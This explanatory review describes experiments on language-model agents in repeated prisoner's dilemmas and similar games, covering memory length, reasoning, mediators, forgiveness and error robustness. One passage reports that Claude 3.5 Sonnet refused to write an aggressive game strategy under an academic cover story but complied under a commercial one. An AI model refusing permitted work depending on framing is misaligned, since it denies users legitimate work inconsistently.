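An experimenter can limit a language-model agent's memory exactly by choosing how many past rounds to include in the prompt. The experimenter can also instruct the agent to write out its reasoning before it moves, or to give only the move. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, through the same formula as the logit rule for learners. The program that runs the game can also replace some of the agent's intended moves with the opposite move, as in the models of random error.

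### Showing the model more of the past

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds each model could see, from 0 to 80. They tested seven models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, they told each model that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should maximize its long-run payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned 200 points, mutual defection 100, and defecting on a cooperator 300.

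The table gives cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from this May 2026 study, averaged over three runs. The other five models are Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Model | Written reasoning | 0 rounds visible | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
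| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 87% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 71% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 82% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other five | Yes | 3–54% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other five | No | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models cooperated almost completely when they could see one previous round, as expected if they reciprocate. Showing them more rounds destroyed cooperation between copies of GPT-OSS-20B, with or without reasoning, but did not reduce the other five models' cooperation. This is a weak test of whether those five forgive defection, because they almost never defected once they could see a previous round, so a longer history only showed them more cooperation.

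The other games were a three-player public goods game, a small version of the Traveler's Dilemma, and a trust game in which one agent decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Some of the declines in these games were much larger. With reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it could see one past round, 51% of the time when it could see two, and 7% of the time when it could see 80.

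Liu and colleagues conclude that more history harmed cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They count Mistral-7B in the trust game among the 18, although its cooperation rate fell only from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with 80.

### Why a long record might prevent recovery

According to Liu and colleagues, an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both moves remain in the prompt for many rounds. As defections accumulate in the prompt, further defection becomes more likely. A short history works as a form of forgiveness because old defections drop out of the prompt.

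Suppose, for example, that two agents defect whenever they can see a past defection, except that each overlooks it half the time. They return to steady cooperation only when every round they can see is CC. The chance of this is 25% if they see only the last round, but about 0.1% if they see the last five, because they then need five CC rounds in a row.

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents' cooperation in the trust game declined because of the length of the record or its content. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the decline. The result doesn't show that the models had been reasoning badly, because any agent that reciprocates should cooperate more with a partner that seems to have cooperated 78 times.

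In another test, one agent saw two past rounds and its partner saw 80. In the trust game, the copy of Llama-4-Scout-17B with the shorter history cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. Shortening only one agent's history therefore wasn't enough to restore cooperation, and it left that agent open to exploitation.

The researchers also measured long-term thinking with a ratio based on word counts in the models' written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, the ratio averaged 0.50 where cooperation remained stable and 0.34 where it declined. They then trained Mistral-7B further on examples of long-term reasoning from the public goods game. Its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the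 extra training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which too much memory also reduced cooperation among human players.

### Does reasoning make models defect?

In the first table, models seem to cooperate more when they reason less. With no visible history, every model cooperated at least 87% of the time when it didn't reason, and most cooperated far less when they did. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that models trained to reason were more likely to take advantage of others' contributions.

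But whether reasoning raises or lowers cooperation depends on the game. The next table compares cooperation rates with and without reasoning in the May 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Game | Rounds visible | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust game | 80 | 100% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Traveler's Dilemma | 80 | 100% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Public goods game | 80 | 0% | 53% |
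| GPT-OSS-120B | Trust game | 10 | 22% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Trust game | 10 | 2% | 39% |

Reasoning made Gemma-3-12B less cooperative in one game and more cooperative in another. The high cooperation rates without reasoning or history also appeared only in some games, and in the trust game all seven models cooperated less than 10% of the time without either. This suggests that a lack of reasoning does not cause cooperation by itself.

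The results for three visible rounds need some caution because some runs meant to exclude reasoning may have included it by mistake. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game with two visible rounds and with five, but only 61% with three, which is close to its 51% with reasoning. Gemma-3-12B's rates without reasoning also jump at three visible rounds in all three games other than the prisoner's dilemma, each time to near its rates with reasoning.

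In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues reported that all six of their models consistently defected, the best reply in a single-round dilemma, with or without reasoning. Together, these results suggest that a model without reasoning gives its trained first response to the particular description of the game, whether that is to cooperate or to defect.

### Mechanisms that give models a reason to cooperate

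Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for models that pursue their own payoffs. These were repeated play with the same partner, play with changing partners whose past behavior agents could see, a mediator to which agents could delegate their move, and payments agreed in advance.

Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. Then, if one agent delegates, the other earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. A payment agreement can work even if neither agent trusts the other. If anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does.

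Payment agreements and mediation restored cooperation most effectively. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied. In simulated populations where the more successful models became more common, the mechanisms produced more cooperation. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by their own payoffs. Cooperation under these mechanisms therefore doesn't depend on agents reasoning poorly or overlooking a profitable defection.

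### How close the models come to Tit for Tat

Pal and colleagues used the usual payoffs. Their basic prompt showed the model only the last round and asked it to reply with a single letter and no explanation. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome, as published in January 2026. The last column shows how often two copies of the same model would cooperate in the long run, calculated as if they kept to these probabilities and each move went wrong 1% of the time.

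| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy | Long-run cooperation with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim Trigger | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% | Between Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Forgiver | 96% |
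| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous Tit for Tat | 96% |

None of the five models played exactly Tit for Tat, which would defect after both CD (the model cooperated and its partner defected) and DD (both defected). Four never cooperated after CD. Most were much readier to cooperate after DD, which an agent must do to escape defection lock-in. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would return to cooperation in the round after mutual defection, while two copies of GPT-4o would never do so without an error.

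Forgiver defects only after being exploited. Two Forgivers don't recover from a single accidental defection, because the exploited agent retaliates just as its partner returns to cooperation, and they then take turns defecting until another error occurs. Forgiver is also vulnerable to Always Defect, which alternately earns 5 points and 1 point against it. That averages the same 3 points as steady cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first, so defecting is better whenever δ is below 1.

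Even so, Claude's strategies won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held between the five models' strategies, when games between copies of the same strategy were counted. Almost all the opponents were willing to cooperate, so these wins are weak evidence of how Forgiver would fare against a determined defector.

A longer memory made Claude Sonnet 4 less forgiving. When the prompt showed two past rounds, it defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated since. The other four models cooperated after mutual cooperation, whatever had happened before.

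### One sentence can change the strategy

Pal and colleagues' original prompt told the models that their reward was the total number of points they collected. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" didn't change the payoffs or the goal, but Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. When the added sentence was "Be a saint" instead, every model except Llama 3.3 70B cooperated unconditionally.

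Neutral information in the prompt could also have a large effect. Llama 3.3 70B changed from Generous Tit for Tat to Grim Trigger when the prompt mentioned a 1% chance that the game would end after each round. By the calculation above, this change would reduce long-run cooperation between two copies of the model from 96% to 1% if moves occasionally went wrong. The model still played Grim Trigger when the chance of ending rose to 50%, although future rounds were then worth far less. Claude Sonnet 4 also kept to one strategy, Forgiver, at every chance of ending tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, however, became less cooperative as the expected game grew shorter.

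These models can adapt to incentives, but wording can matter more. This supports the view that much of their cooperation comes from trained habits when the prompt asks for an immediate answer.

When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. The other four models cooperated throughout, so GPT-5 beat each by 32 points to 27. The four gave up 2 points they could have taken without risk of retaliation. Backward induction leads to defection from the first round, but none of the models played that way. A finite automaton may be unable to count to the last round, but these models were given the number of rounds and the full history.

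### Strategies written by models and played with errors

Willis and colleagues tested whether strategies written by ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could withstand errors. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated in the first round and then played much like Tit for Tat. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection in order to escape it, although nobody had specifically requested this.

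The programs played 1,000 rounds per match with the usual payoffs. In the version with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents in which high scorers were more likely to be copied, until all the agents had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models, using 500 simulations for each condition.

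The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over with the most direct of three prompt styles. The figures for the first two models are from 2025 and the rest from 2026. If attitude made no difference to success, the rate would be 33% from an equal start and 67% from a start with eight aggressive agents.

| Model | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, 10% errors | Eight aggressive agents, no errors | Eight aggressive agents, 10% errors |
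|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

From an equal start, errors helped aggressive strategies for all six models, including under the other two styles of prompt. Errors also made it harder for a few cooperators to displace an aggressive majority in five of the six cases. Random moves were therefore not a general way out of mutual defection.

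The likely reason is that the models prefer strategies resembling Tit for Tat. Without errors, a Tit for Tat agent earns 3 points a round against a copy of itself, while Always Defect earns about 1 against Tit for Tat. With 10% errors, the payoffs are 2.25 and 1.60, so reciprocators lose two thirds of their advantage over defectors. More forgiveness would help, since two Generous Tit for Tat agents with q = 1/3 would still cooperate in about 79% of rounds.

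Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to errors by the fall in cooperative takeovers. Averaged over the three prompt styles, the fall was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure also leaves out neutral strategies, which are nearly as cooperative. The newer Claude model looks more sensitive if one instead counts the rise in aggressive takeovers, which averaged 17 points compared with 12 for the older model, so there is no clear evidence that newer models write strategies that cope better with errors.

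Another prompt style asked the model to criticize and rewrite its strategy. In all six models, this raised the payoff that aggressive strategies earned against each other. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.43 points a round, which requires a good deal of cooperation. Here, more deliberation made supposedly aggressive strategies more cooperative.

### Differences between developers and generations

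*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds known and the full history visible. The table gives some results from April 2026, pooled across these games.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner's C | After partner's D |
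|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

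Special training in reasoning made little difference to cooperation in the two direct comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "Thinking" version 26.5%. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. The ordinary versions could also write out some reasoning, so these comparisons don't show the effect of removing reasoning entirely.

Affonso finds that a model's developer is a better predictor of cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability, but the models did not all face the same opponents. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies. The other 16 also played against each other. An agent that reciprocates will cooperate less if it meets more defectors, so part of the difference in cooperation between the two groups may be due to their opponents.

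The models that reciprocated rarely forgave defection. Affonso suggests that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9%, typical of Anthropic's models, prevent permanent lock-in. But an agent with a 4.5% forgiveness rate takes about 22 rounds on average to forgive a partner that keeps defecting, more than twice the length of these games. Two agents that exactly followed Claude Opus 4.6's average responses would cooperate in only about 38% of rounds in the long run, even if both started by cooperating.

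The models also behaved differently from one another in round 10, the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational agent imitates Tit for Tat until the end approaches. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

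### What these games reveal about deployed agents

Such simple games may reveal little about deployed agents, because the points have no real value and the models were probably trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues disguised the game, for example as a negotiation over trade rules, but the models still wrote strategies based on game theory. A test may therefore partly measure a model's recall of the standard advice.

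The story used to describe a game can affect how a language model acts even when the payoffs stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientists deciding whether to share findings with a colleague. It stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the setting from academic science to commercial engineering. An agent that cooperates under one description of a game may therefore defect under another.

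Results for the same model can also conflict. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see any history. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's pooled results, however, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. The studies used different prompts, temperatures and games, any of which could explain the difference. If these can change the results so much, a single cooperation rate is a poor guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

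Affonso argues that these tendencies matter for agents that negotiate or buy things for people, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether they carry over to negotiations in ordinary language or interactions with real economic stakes. Planned tests with different cover stories did not take place on a large scale, and the nine most capable models played each pairing only once.

The experiments are more useful for identifying possible causes of failure than for ranking models. A deployed agent also acts on instructions and a record of past events, so an old defection could keep influencing it, as it did in the trust game. Its owner could test this by giving the agent its real instructions and a realistic record, inserting one accidental defection, and counting the rounds until cooperation returns. The owner could then repeat the test with a shorter record, with and without written reasoning,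 and against a partner that keeps defecting.
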